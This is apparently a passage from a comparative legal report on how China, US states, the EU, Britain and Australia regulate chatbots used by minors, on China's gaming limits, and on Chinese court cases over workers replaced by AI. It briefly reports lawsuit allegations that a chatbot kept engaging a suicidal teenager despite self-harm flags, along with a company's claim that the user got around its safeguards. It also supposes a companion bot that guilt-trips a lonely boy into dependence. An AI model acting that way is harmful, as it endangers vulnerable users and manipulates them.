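It is unclear whether every chatbot needs a minor mode. The article on minor mode lists games, live streaming, audio and video, social networking "and other" services, which could include chatbots. The 2022 algorithm rules make this more likely, since they cover algorithms that generate content and, as 解, 任 and 周 summarise them, call for a minor mode that limits content and time. A company that knowingly serves children without a minor mode is taking a legal risk.

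Companies that handle minors' data must also audit their handling of it every year. In December 2025 the CAC opened an online system for filing the audit reports and gave companies until the end of January to file. *国家网信办启动未成年人个人信息保护合规审计报送* (Han Kun data compliance team, 2026) points out that the CAC's notice has no size threshold, so even a small chatbot company with a few young users has to report.

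Two further texts followed in 2026. On 11 February, the CAC and seven other authorities adopted measures for identifying platforms that have a very large number of young users or a significant impact on them (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration adopted measures for identifying internet platform service providers*). Under the 2024 Regulations, these platforms must regularly assess their effects on minors and set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders. The largest chatbots are obvious candidates if the regulator counts chatbots as platforms.

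The other text, in force since 1 March, classifies content that may harm minors. This includes content that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, offend against public morals, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification measures for online information* describes this content as lawful, and the main duties concern warnings and placement. Mok's (2026) statement in *Measures for the Classification of Online Information* that the CAC "prohibits" such material is therefore too strong. Fang and colleagues add that the measures call for precautions against the spread of such content through generative AI.

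Unlike a companion service, an ordinary chatbot is allowed to generate such content for minors. A duty about where content is placed also does not easily apply to a chatbot, because it has no list of trending topics and writes a new answer to each question.

### Minor mode on the phone

The CAC's guidelines on minor mode, issued on 15 November 2024, extend the mode from single apps to the whole phone. A parent turns it on once, and the device, its apps and the app store all switch to it. This closes a gap left by separate limits for each app, which let a child allowed one hour in each of five apps spend five hours in total.

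The draft of August 2023 proposed these limits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Proposes to Limit Children's Smartphone Time*:

| Age | Daily limit in the 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Under 8 | 40 minutes |
| 8 to 15 | 1 hour |
| 16 and 17 | 2 hours |

The draft would also have shut off most services between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Even the draft let parents change the limits, as Fortune (2023) reported, though foreign headlines presented them as a cap on children's screen time. The final guidelines recommend daily totals, which the phone applies by default until a parent changes them. A CAC official described the document as guidance and told reporters that the restrictions were neither compulsory nor uniform, according to Xinhua (2024).

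Emergency and educational services don't count towards the daily total. Chatbots are hard to classify under this rule because a child can use the same app to learn about photosynthesis and to gossip about classmates. Content controls are also hard to apply to them. Apps in minor mode are supposed to draw on a pool of vetted material sorted by age, with audio recommended for children under three, but a chatbot has no fixed pool to vet, so its maker has to filter questions and answers as they come.

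Phone makers including Honor, OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi, and platforms such as Douyin and WeChat, published user manuals for the new minor mode in April 2025, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025). Few families seem to have adopted it. In the survey data that Fang and colleagues use, 48.3% of minors had never used minor mode or didn't know of it, and only 23.9% used it often or always. Fang and colleagues partly blame the content, which leans towards science and lessons, while most children go online for entertainment and to talk to friends.

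### What schools may do

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) divides pupils by stage:

| Stage | Pupils' use of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Primary school | No independent use of open-ended content generation; teachers may use it as a classroom aid |
| Middle school (grades 7 to 9) | Some exploration of the logic of generated content |
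| High school (grades 10 to 12) | Exploratory learning that includes how the technology works |

The guide defines neither "independently" nor "open-ended". Presumably a chatbot that will write a poem or a book report is open-ended, and a maths program that picks the next exercise from a fixed set is not. A class that questions a chatbot together, with the teacher typing, is not using it independently. A nine-year-old who uses one at home with her father probably isn't either, though the guide is about schools and cannot control use at home.

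The advice to older pupils is not to copy AI answers into their homework, use AI in exams or type personal information into AI tools.

The wording is stricter for teachers, who may not let AI replace their teaching or use it directly to answer pupils' questions. They must not enter exam questions or personal data into AI tools, and should avoid grading pupils directly on AI output or relying too much on software meant to detect AI writing. Local education authorities should draw up a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use.

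Some of this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide. The guide recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer pupils' questions in areas short of staff, which looks like the practice it forbids ordinary teachers from using. It also suggests that pupils, guided by teachers and parents, confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over schoolwork. The guide predates the Companion Measures, under which such an assistant may now count as a companion service.

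The guide does not bind pupils, parents or AI companies. An advisory committee of the ministry wrote it, and it contains no penalties. Zou (2025) writes in *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* that primary pupils "are prohibited" from independent use, which matches the guide's wording but overstates its legal force. The difference may be small for a teacher at a state school, because she answers to her employer for ignoring the guide once the local education bureau or the head adopts it as policy.

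### Teaching AI while limiting it

In a second document released on the same day in May 2025, the committee asked schools to teach AI at every level. People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) describes a tiered system in which pupils return to the subject in more depth as they grow older. AI literacy is also to count in pupils' general evaluation, according to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*.

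Guangzhou's plan for AI in schools, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施*, requires at least three AI lessons a term in grades 1 and 2, and at least one every two weeks from grade 3 to grade 8. Xiamen's list of classroom uses for AI, *教师人工智能应用场景参考框架*, includes a chatbot that plays a character and engages pupils in open-ended discussion.

The two policies are compatible as long as an adult runs the session, because an eight-year-old can learn that a chatbot makes things up without using one alone. The harder problem is that the same pupil can go home after the lesson and use the same chatbot on a phone.

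### The gaming limits as a model

China's strictest limits on children's screen time are its rules for online games, and much of what later appeared in its AI rules came from them. From November 2019, game companies could let minors play for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors may play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with their real identity, and the company logs minors out at the end of the hour, which parents cannot extend.

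For chatbots, the authorities kept the idea of a duty on the provider and a special mode for children, but left out the compulsory time limits used for gaming. That may have been wise, since chatbots can help with homework. Evidence from gaming therefore concerns a much stricter policy than any that now applies to AI.

### Did the gaming limits work?

The best-known study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), found no sign that the 2019 limits on playtime reduced heavy gaming. It used records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered about 7 billion hours of play in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the limits to 11 weeks after.

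The researchers counted a profile as a heavy player in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days. The share of heavy players rose from 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% after, which made the odds 1.14 times as high. The team had decided in advance that only a doubling would be practically important, so it did not conclude that the policy had backfired. The share rose more over the same months in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had no such policy. A separate analysis of 10,000 profiles through the whole period also found no fall. A check around the 2021 limits found no fall either, with average weekly play rising from 1.29 to 1.51 hours.

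A great strength of the Unity data is that they record behaviour rather than what children admit to, but they contain no ages. Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, stopping all of them would have lowered the figure only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A modest rise in heavy play among adults could completely hide that drop.

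The data also come mainly from small developers. These developers may have ignored the rules, and children shut out of Tencent's games may have moved to theirs. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge these limits but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their results rule out a large fall in play across this part of the industry, but they are much weaker evidence about whether children played less.

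Studies whose data distinguish children from adults mostly find that children's gaming fell. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) uses a national survey to compare minors with young adults before and after the 2021 limits. Minors' gaming dropped sharply, though compliance was incomplete. Wang's earlier draft, which looks at high-school students aged 16 to 19, estimates that minors' total internet use fell by 56 minutes a day. Neither version detects an improvement in grades or finds clear evidence of more studying, and the published one reports tentative signs of lower mental well-being.

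The questionnaire results are similar but need more caution. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils, of whom 93.6% reported complying with the 2021 limits. Their average daily play fell from 60 minutes to 44. That is still about five hours a week, while the law allows three in a week without a public holiday. The researchers note that pupils may have included offline games, which the limits don't cover. Some may also have defined compliance loosely.

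In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also report a fall in play time among 459 rural adolescents. But they first surveyed the adolescents in September 2021, after the new limits had begun, and had no comparison group.

### Borrowed accounts and other screens

Children get around the limits mainly with help from adults, who may not know they are helping. According to Yang and colleagues, children register with a parent's identity card, get a relative to pass the face scan, or borrow or buy an account. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 430 heavy gamers surveyed in 2021, 14% used a family member's identity and 3% rented accounts. Wang's draft cites reports from parents and pupils that put the use of parents'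 accounts at about a third. In the data from Fang and colleagues, 22% of minors thought there were many ways round the limits, but this doesn't measure how many minors used them.

In *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, Xiao criticises the survey of heavy gamers for leaving out the 2019 limits. The omission matters because everyone in the sample had played online for at least two hours a day before the 2021 change, when the legal limit was already 90 minutes on an ordinary day. Many of them must have been evading the older rule or playing games whose makers didn't apply it.

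When these heavy gamers could not play games, 59% watched short videos and 36% played sports. Wang, in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, finds a similar shift in mobile app data, with use of social media and e-books rising and use of education apps falling.

The 2021 gaming limits probably reduced how much children played but did little for their schoolwork. A compulsory limit on chatbots would be easier to evade. Game companies check players' identities, while chatbots often require only a phone number, and a child who loses access to one can switch to another. A chatbot limit might also do more harm, because it would block homework help as well as idle chat.

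### A 13-year-old's Friday

Consider an eighth-grader in Guangzhou who has her own chatbot account and a phone on which her parents can turn on minor mode.

| Time | What happens | Rule that applies | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | She arrives at school with her phone | Law on the Protection of Minors: no phones in class without permission (binding) | The school |
| 10 a.m. | Her class checks a chatbot's answer against the textbook | Guangzhou's plan and the school guide (policy) | The school and the education bureau |
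| 2 p.m. | A teacher wants to paste her essay, with her name on it, into a chatbot for a grade | Personal Information Protection Law (binding); school guide on data and grading (guidance) | The school |
| 5 p.m. | She asks her own chatbot to explain an equation | Guardian's consent for her data, and Article 10 on over-reliance (both binding) | The chatbot company |
| 6 p.m. | She copies its next answer into her homework | School guide (guidance) and any rules of the school | Her teacher |
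| 7 p.m. | She asks it to be her boyfriend, and it plays along night after night | Ban on virtual partners for minors (binding) | The chatbot company |
| 8 p.m. | She plays an online game | The 2021 gaming limit (binding) | The game company, which logs her out at 9 |
| 10.30 p.m. | She is still chatting in bed | Minor mode's night-time pause (optional) | Her parents, if they choose to turn it on |

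China's rules don't limit the hours when children can use ordinary chatbots. Online game companies, however, must refuse children altogether on some days, such as an ordinary Thursday. Companies need parental consent to process a child's data until the child turns 14, while the gaming limits apply until 18.

Using her grandmother's phone would change the girl's evening more than reaching any age threshold would. If she logs in to the game with her grandmother's account and nobody asks for a face scan, the company takes her for her grandmother, who may play all night. A chatbot on that phone would not be running in minor mode and, unless the girl gave her age away, there would be no particular sign that the user was a child.

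## Western rules on children and chatbots

China bans virtual partners for minors, but California, New York and the European Union do not. Western rules on chatbots mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to software, respond when someone mentions suicide, and keep sexual material away from children. Several American states will go further in 2027, when their limits on simulated romance with minors take effect.

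Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York (since 5 November 2025), California (since 1 January 2026) and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Europe and Australia regulate chatbots through broader laws on AI, data and online safety.

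### Which chatbots the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants in smart speakers.

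New York's definition is narrower. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a companion simulates a sustained human relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

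If a 16-year-old talks to a general assistant every night about his parents' divorce, the assistant is plausibly a companion under California's law, because the definition depends on what the software can do and people clearly don't use it only for productivity. New York's law doesn't cover the assistant if it only answers him. If it asks unprompted how he is coping, it may meet the definition, unless its maker can show that it designed and marketed the product primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

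Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid much of this argument by covering any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have been trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

### Who counts as a child, and how the company finds out

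American federal law protects children's data only until they turn 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under that age. A 13-year-old can therefore open an account without a parent's consent, while in China a child must be 14 to do so.

New York's AI companion law treats users of all ages alike. California's imposes extra duties for minors, but only for a user "the operator knows is a minor", and it does not require the operator to find out. A company that never asks about age therefore has fewer duties than one that does, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, should weaken that incentive from January 2027. Operating systems will then pass a user's age bracket to apps, and a developer that receives this signal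 will count as knowing the user's age.

Colorado and Georgia will require companies to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods. Georgia will require this only where it is proportionate to the risk of a child reaching features that may generate sexual content.

Age checks have critics in the United States too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose argues that many of them copy methods that already failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

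### What companies may not offer a minor

SB 243 bans little outright. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law allows a virtual boyfriend that sends a 14-year-old affectionate messages all evening. New York's law has no content rules for minors.

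California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have required companion chatbots to meet basic safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243 because he feared that it might amount to a total ban. Common Sense Media, the campaign group that sponsored the bill, blames industry lobbying in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

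Other states have since passed much of what Newsom rejected. Connecticut will forbid companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon will require operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's law restricts "mimicking romantic partnership" with minors, according to a law firm's summary quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and come close to China's ban on virtual partners.

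California and New York have also revisited their rules. CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills, lists SB 1119 as enacted. It replaces SB 243's duties for known minors with a separate chapter on children's safety. A statute passed in an ordinary session normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so SB 243's duties still apply in December 2026. An earlier version of SB 1119 provided for annual independent audits and lawsuits by prosecutors and injured children, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*.

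New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on minors on 5 June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The bill would require age verification and prohibit features that simulate emotional relationships, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. On 1 September, Tobey and colleagues still listed New York as one of the two states without stronger duties for minors.

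### What happens in a crisis

California and New York both bar operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. New York also requires reasonable efforts to detect when users express such thoughts. California requires operators to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, to publish details of the protocol and, from 1 July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made.

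The Chinese rule brings in a guardian or emergency contact, while the two American laws leave the user to call the number on the screen. The Chinese rule may be safer for a teenager who is too distressed to phone a stranger, but less safe for one who is afraid of her parents.

Some of the new state laws require more than a hotline number. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being referred to a hotline. The protocols in Georgia and Washington also cover eating disorders, and those in Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats against other people.

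### How often the chatbot must remind the user

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals in eleven states:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour |

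The content of the reminder also varies. New York's notice tells users that they are not communicating with a human, and it must also appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day. California's notice for minors also advises them to take a break. The state requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human.

If a 15-year-old chats with a companion chatbot without a break from 4 p.m. until just after 10 p.m., California requires reminders at 7 and 10, provided the operator knows her age. New York requires them at 4, 7 and 10, and China at 6, 8 and 10. Washington's law would require six. She can dismiss them all and keep chatting, because none of these laws requires the service to stop.

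### Who can sue

SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so a court may have to decide whether each missed reminder is a separate violation.

Only New York's attorney general can bring a case under the state's companion chatbot law. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day go into a suicide prevention fund. A parent whose child used a companion chatbot with no crisis protocol must therefore persuade the attorney general to act or sue under general law. Washington's law will allow private lawsuits, according to a law firm's note on it.

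### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Parents began suing under general law before any of these statutes existed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the product was defective because it imitated human habits of speech, let characters insist they were real people, and did nothing effective when her son wrote about suicide.

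Character.AI replied that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let the product liability claims proceed. The company and Google settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. The settlement decided no point of law and Conway's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, so *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, overstates the outcome by calling it a judicial precedent.

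The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that ChatGPT kept the conversation going. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine got around its safeguards in breach of its terms and had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case was still in pre-trial when the Fudan report came out in July 2026.

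These families also changed the politics. McQue describes a Colorado mother, Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Bereaved parents attended a Senate committee's vote on a federal ban. The new chapter in California's SB 1119 was titled "Adam's Law" in the version on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* page.

Companies adopted age limits while the cases were pending. In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and bring in age checks by an outside firm. OpenAI introduced parental controls and later added software that predicts whether a user is a minor. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico over child safety. Character.AI's limit is wider than China's legal ban because it covers virtual friends as well as virtual girlfriends, but companies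 can reverse their own policies at any time.

### Washington, D.C.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, so the inquiry itself imposes no safety duties.

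No US federal law on companion chatbots is in force. The strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to a press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Its ban would go further than China's, which covers only AI partners and relatives. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups find the bill's wording too broad.

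The House passed a package on children's online safety on 29 June. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee approved four competing proposals in August, some of which deal with chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless". One of the four is the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Fudan report wrongly treats as already law. The two chambers still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

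The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes another bill, the CHATBOT Act. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) argues that Congress would be making a decision that belongs to parents.

### The European Union, Britain and Australia

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

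A virtual girlfriend that is kind to a 15-year-old does not meet this test, but one that makes a lonely boy feel guilty whenever he tries to leave, until he stops going to school, could well meet it. European regulators have to show distortion and likely harm in each case, whereas the Chinese ban applies even if the relationship is harmless.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The information must come no later than the first interaction, and the article does not require reminders after that.

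The EU's data protection law sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data, but member states may lower it to 13. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, an American companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no age check. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors' safety and privacy. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which probably includes an app on which users publish characters for others to chat with, but probably not a private chatbot. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

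Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It covers chatbots that search the web or produce pornography, and those that users create and share, but not every private conversation with a bot. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

Australia has gone furthest of the three on age checks. Since March 2026, industry codes that its online safety regulator can enforce have required AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm content from under-18s, and to check users' ages if the service allows such content. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts does not cover stand-alone chatbots.

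### Procedures or values?

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues that the United States and China start from different ideas of the user. American law treats AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational individual who can decide for himself once he knows he is talking to a machine. The state intervenes only in extreme cases, such as suicide. Chinese law treats the user as part of a family and a society, and limits the kind of relationship that software may build with him.

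The history of the American bills gives this some support. The first version of SB 243 would have barred operators from giving minors unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, and required outside audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and trade groups opposed the cost of audits. Both provisions were dropped. New York's first draft also covered financial harm and violence against others, and let injured users sue.

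But Xin compares China with only two American laws, both from 2025, and Oregon's and Washington's limits on simulated romance do not fit the theory. A company cannot satisfy those limits by disclosing that the chatbot is software, because legislators in both states have decided that the relationship itself is bad for children. Colorado's law likewise targets responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support.

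For China, the comparison uses the December 2025 draft. The draft's ban on simulated relatives for the elderly was among the best evidence for Xin's reading, but the final text dropped it. The final text also contains plenty of procedure.

Free speech protections may also explain why American law is cautious. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have First Amendment rights and a state has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. A ban on romantic dialogue between chatbots and children could meet the same objection.

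Rules about design have done better in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely upheld California's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors, though it rejected a limit on showing the number of "likes" because that limit concerned content. In March 2026 the same court kept parts of another California law on hold because terms in its rules on data use and manipulative design were probably too vague. China's ban on designing services with the aim of replacing social contact would be easy to challenge as too vague.

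American legislators may therefore hold much the same values as Chinese regulators and still write procedural rules, because those rules are the most likely to survive a free speech challenge. The unanimous committee vote for the GUARD Act suggests this. But free speech law does not explain every decision. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 without a court forcing him to, and New York gave up private lawsuits although the First Amendment did not require it.

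Xin's contrast works best for adults. The later Fudan report argues that adults are vulnerable too, and cites a study in *Science* in which 11 AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 49% more often than people did. China and the US both let adults have virtual spouses, but the Companion Measures forbid emotional manipulation of users of any age, while California and New York give adults little protection beyond a notice and a crisis referral.

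The table shows the rules in force in December 2026.

| | China | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits that matter | 14 and 18 | 18, plus 13 for data under federal law | None in the companion law; 13 for data under federal law | 13 to 16 for data, depending on the country |
| Virtual partner for a minor | Prohibited | Allowed, with limits on sexual content | Allowed | Allowed unless it exploits the child's age and is likely to cause significant harm |
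| Finding out age | Effective measures to identify minors | No duty under SB 243 | No duty under the companion law | No general duty for private chatbots |
| User mentions suicide | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Crisis referral under a published protocol | Detection and crisis referral | No specific duty in the AI Act |
| Reminders | Every 2 hours, all users | Every 3 hours, known minors | At the start and every 3 hours, all users | Notice by the first interaction, unless obvious |
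| Who can act on a breach | Regulators | Injured users | Attorney general | Regulators; individuals for data protection breaches |

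## When an employer may dismiss a worker replaced by AI

No Chinese statute forbids an employer to replace workers with AI. A company may buy software that does the work of its whole accounts department, but it may dismiss the accountants only on grounds set out in the Labour Contract Law. Bringing in AI is not one of those grounds, as 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) points out. Under the at-will rule in most of the United States, the company would need no reason to dismiss them.

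Employers have therefore tried to justify these dismissals under Article 40(3), which covers a major change in objective circumstances. Arbitration panels and courts in at least four cities have ruled against them.

### The conditions in Article 40(3)

The statute, available in both languages in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012), allows a dismissal under Article 40(3) only if all of the following are true:

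- the objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have undergone a major change;
- the change has made the contract impossible to perform;
- the employer has discussed changing the contract with the employee, and they have failed to agree.

The employer must also pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's salary. Article 43 requires it to tell the trade union its reasons beforehand. Article 42 protects some people from this kind of dismissal, including pregnant women, employees on statutory sick leave, and anyone with 15 years' service who is less than five years from retirement. People on probation can't be dismissed this way either, because Article 21 leaves Article 40(3) off the list of grounds for dismissing them.

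The statute does not define "objective circumstances". Courts still look to an explanation the labour ministry wrote in 1994 for an older law. Under that explanation, the term covers force majeure and other events that prevent all or part of the contract from being performed, such as the company relocating, being taken over or transferring its assets. It excludes the grounds for collective redundancy, which a separate article covers.

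Beijing's definition is narrower. In April 2024 the city's high court and labour arbitration commission limited it to changes that neither side could foresee when they signed the contract. The change must also make the contract's main terms impossible to perform, or so costly that holding the employer to them would be plainly unfair. Their examples are natural disasters, and relocations, shutdowns or changes of product that result from new laws or policies.

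### The map data collector in Beijing

Labour disputes in China go to an arbitration panel first, and the losing side can usually sue afterwards. Liu won at every stage in the first of these cases to become widely known.

Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 his company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). The panel held that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to keep up with the market. According to 北京日报's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025), the panel regarded this as a normal business risk that the company had tried to pass on to Liu. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the employer also had too little evidence that it had discussed a contract change with him, and that two courts upheld the result.

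Liu was entitled to twice the normal severance pay. Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* puts the award at 791,815 yuan. That amount is consistent with a salary of about 25,000 yuan a month, but Leodex is a minor news site, and its headline refers to "mass layoffs" when the case concerned one man's dismissal.

The Beijing labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

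### Zhou in Hangzhou

Zhou had been a quality supervisor at a technology company since November 2022, earning 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the answers of large language models and filtered out illegal or private content. When the models could do the checking themselves, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*.

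The company lost in arbitration, in the district court and on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026, found no major change and no proof that the contract had become impossible to perform. It also held that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court's finding that there were no "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties".

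The award was 261,695 yuan, according to 新浪网's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026). Zhou almost certainly got this on top of the 311,695 yuan the company had offered him, though headlines such as Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* make it look as though he won less than the offer. The figures match exactly if his normal severance was 286,695 yuan. The offer would then be that severance plus a month's salary. Zhou would have been due double the severance, or 573,390 yuan in all, and the award would be what remained after subtracting the offer.

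Severance of that size corresponds to about eleven and a half years' service, but Zhou had been a supervisor for little more than two. 浙江日报's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026) reports that he had moved to the company, a new subsidiary, from a finance firm. His earlier years therefore probably counted.

### Wei in Guangzhou and Kang in Yantai

Wei had worked for more than three years as a graphic designer when his company abolished the post, arguing that AI could do the work. In the same reorganisation it created the post of "full-project designer". The company paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. It later told the court that it had offered him the new post orally, but it could prove only that they had talked about money.

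The Nansha district court awarded Wei about another 35,000 yuan, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award. China Daily reports that he lost his job in 2024; the court published the details in June 2026. Chen Shiyuan, a judge at the appeal court, explains in 赵青's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article, that the company evidently still needed designers, since it claimed to have a job for one. The company had not shown that it had trained Wei or that no suitable post existed.

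In the newest case, from Yantai in Shandong, Kang, a cashier since 2015, lost the job in 2024 after the company automated its finance system. Before opening talks, the company had already decided that Kang was unsuited to its vacancies, and it then said that it would not pursue a transfer. Its own trade union objected in writing. The court ordered the company to pay a further 78,000 yuan, as 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) reports.

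Each of the four employers either made a poor offer or could not prove that it had held real talks, so a court could have ruled for all four workers even if it had accepted AI as a major change in objective circumstances. The cases do not show how a court would rule if an employer made a fair, documented offer and the worker refused it.

### Is AI the employer's own risk?

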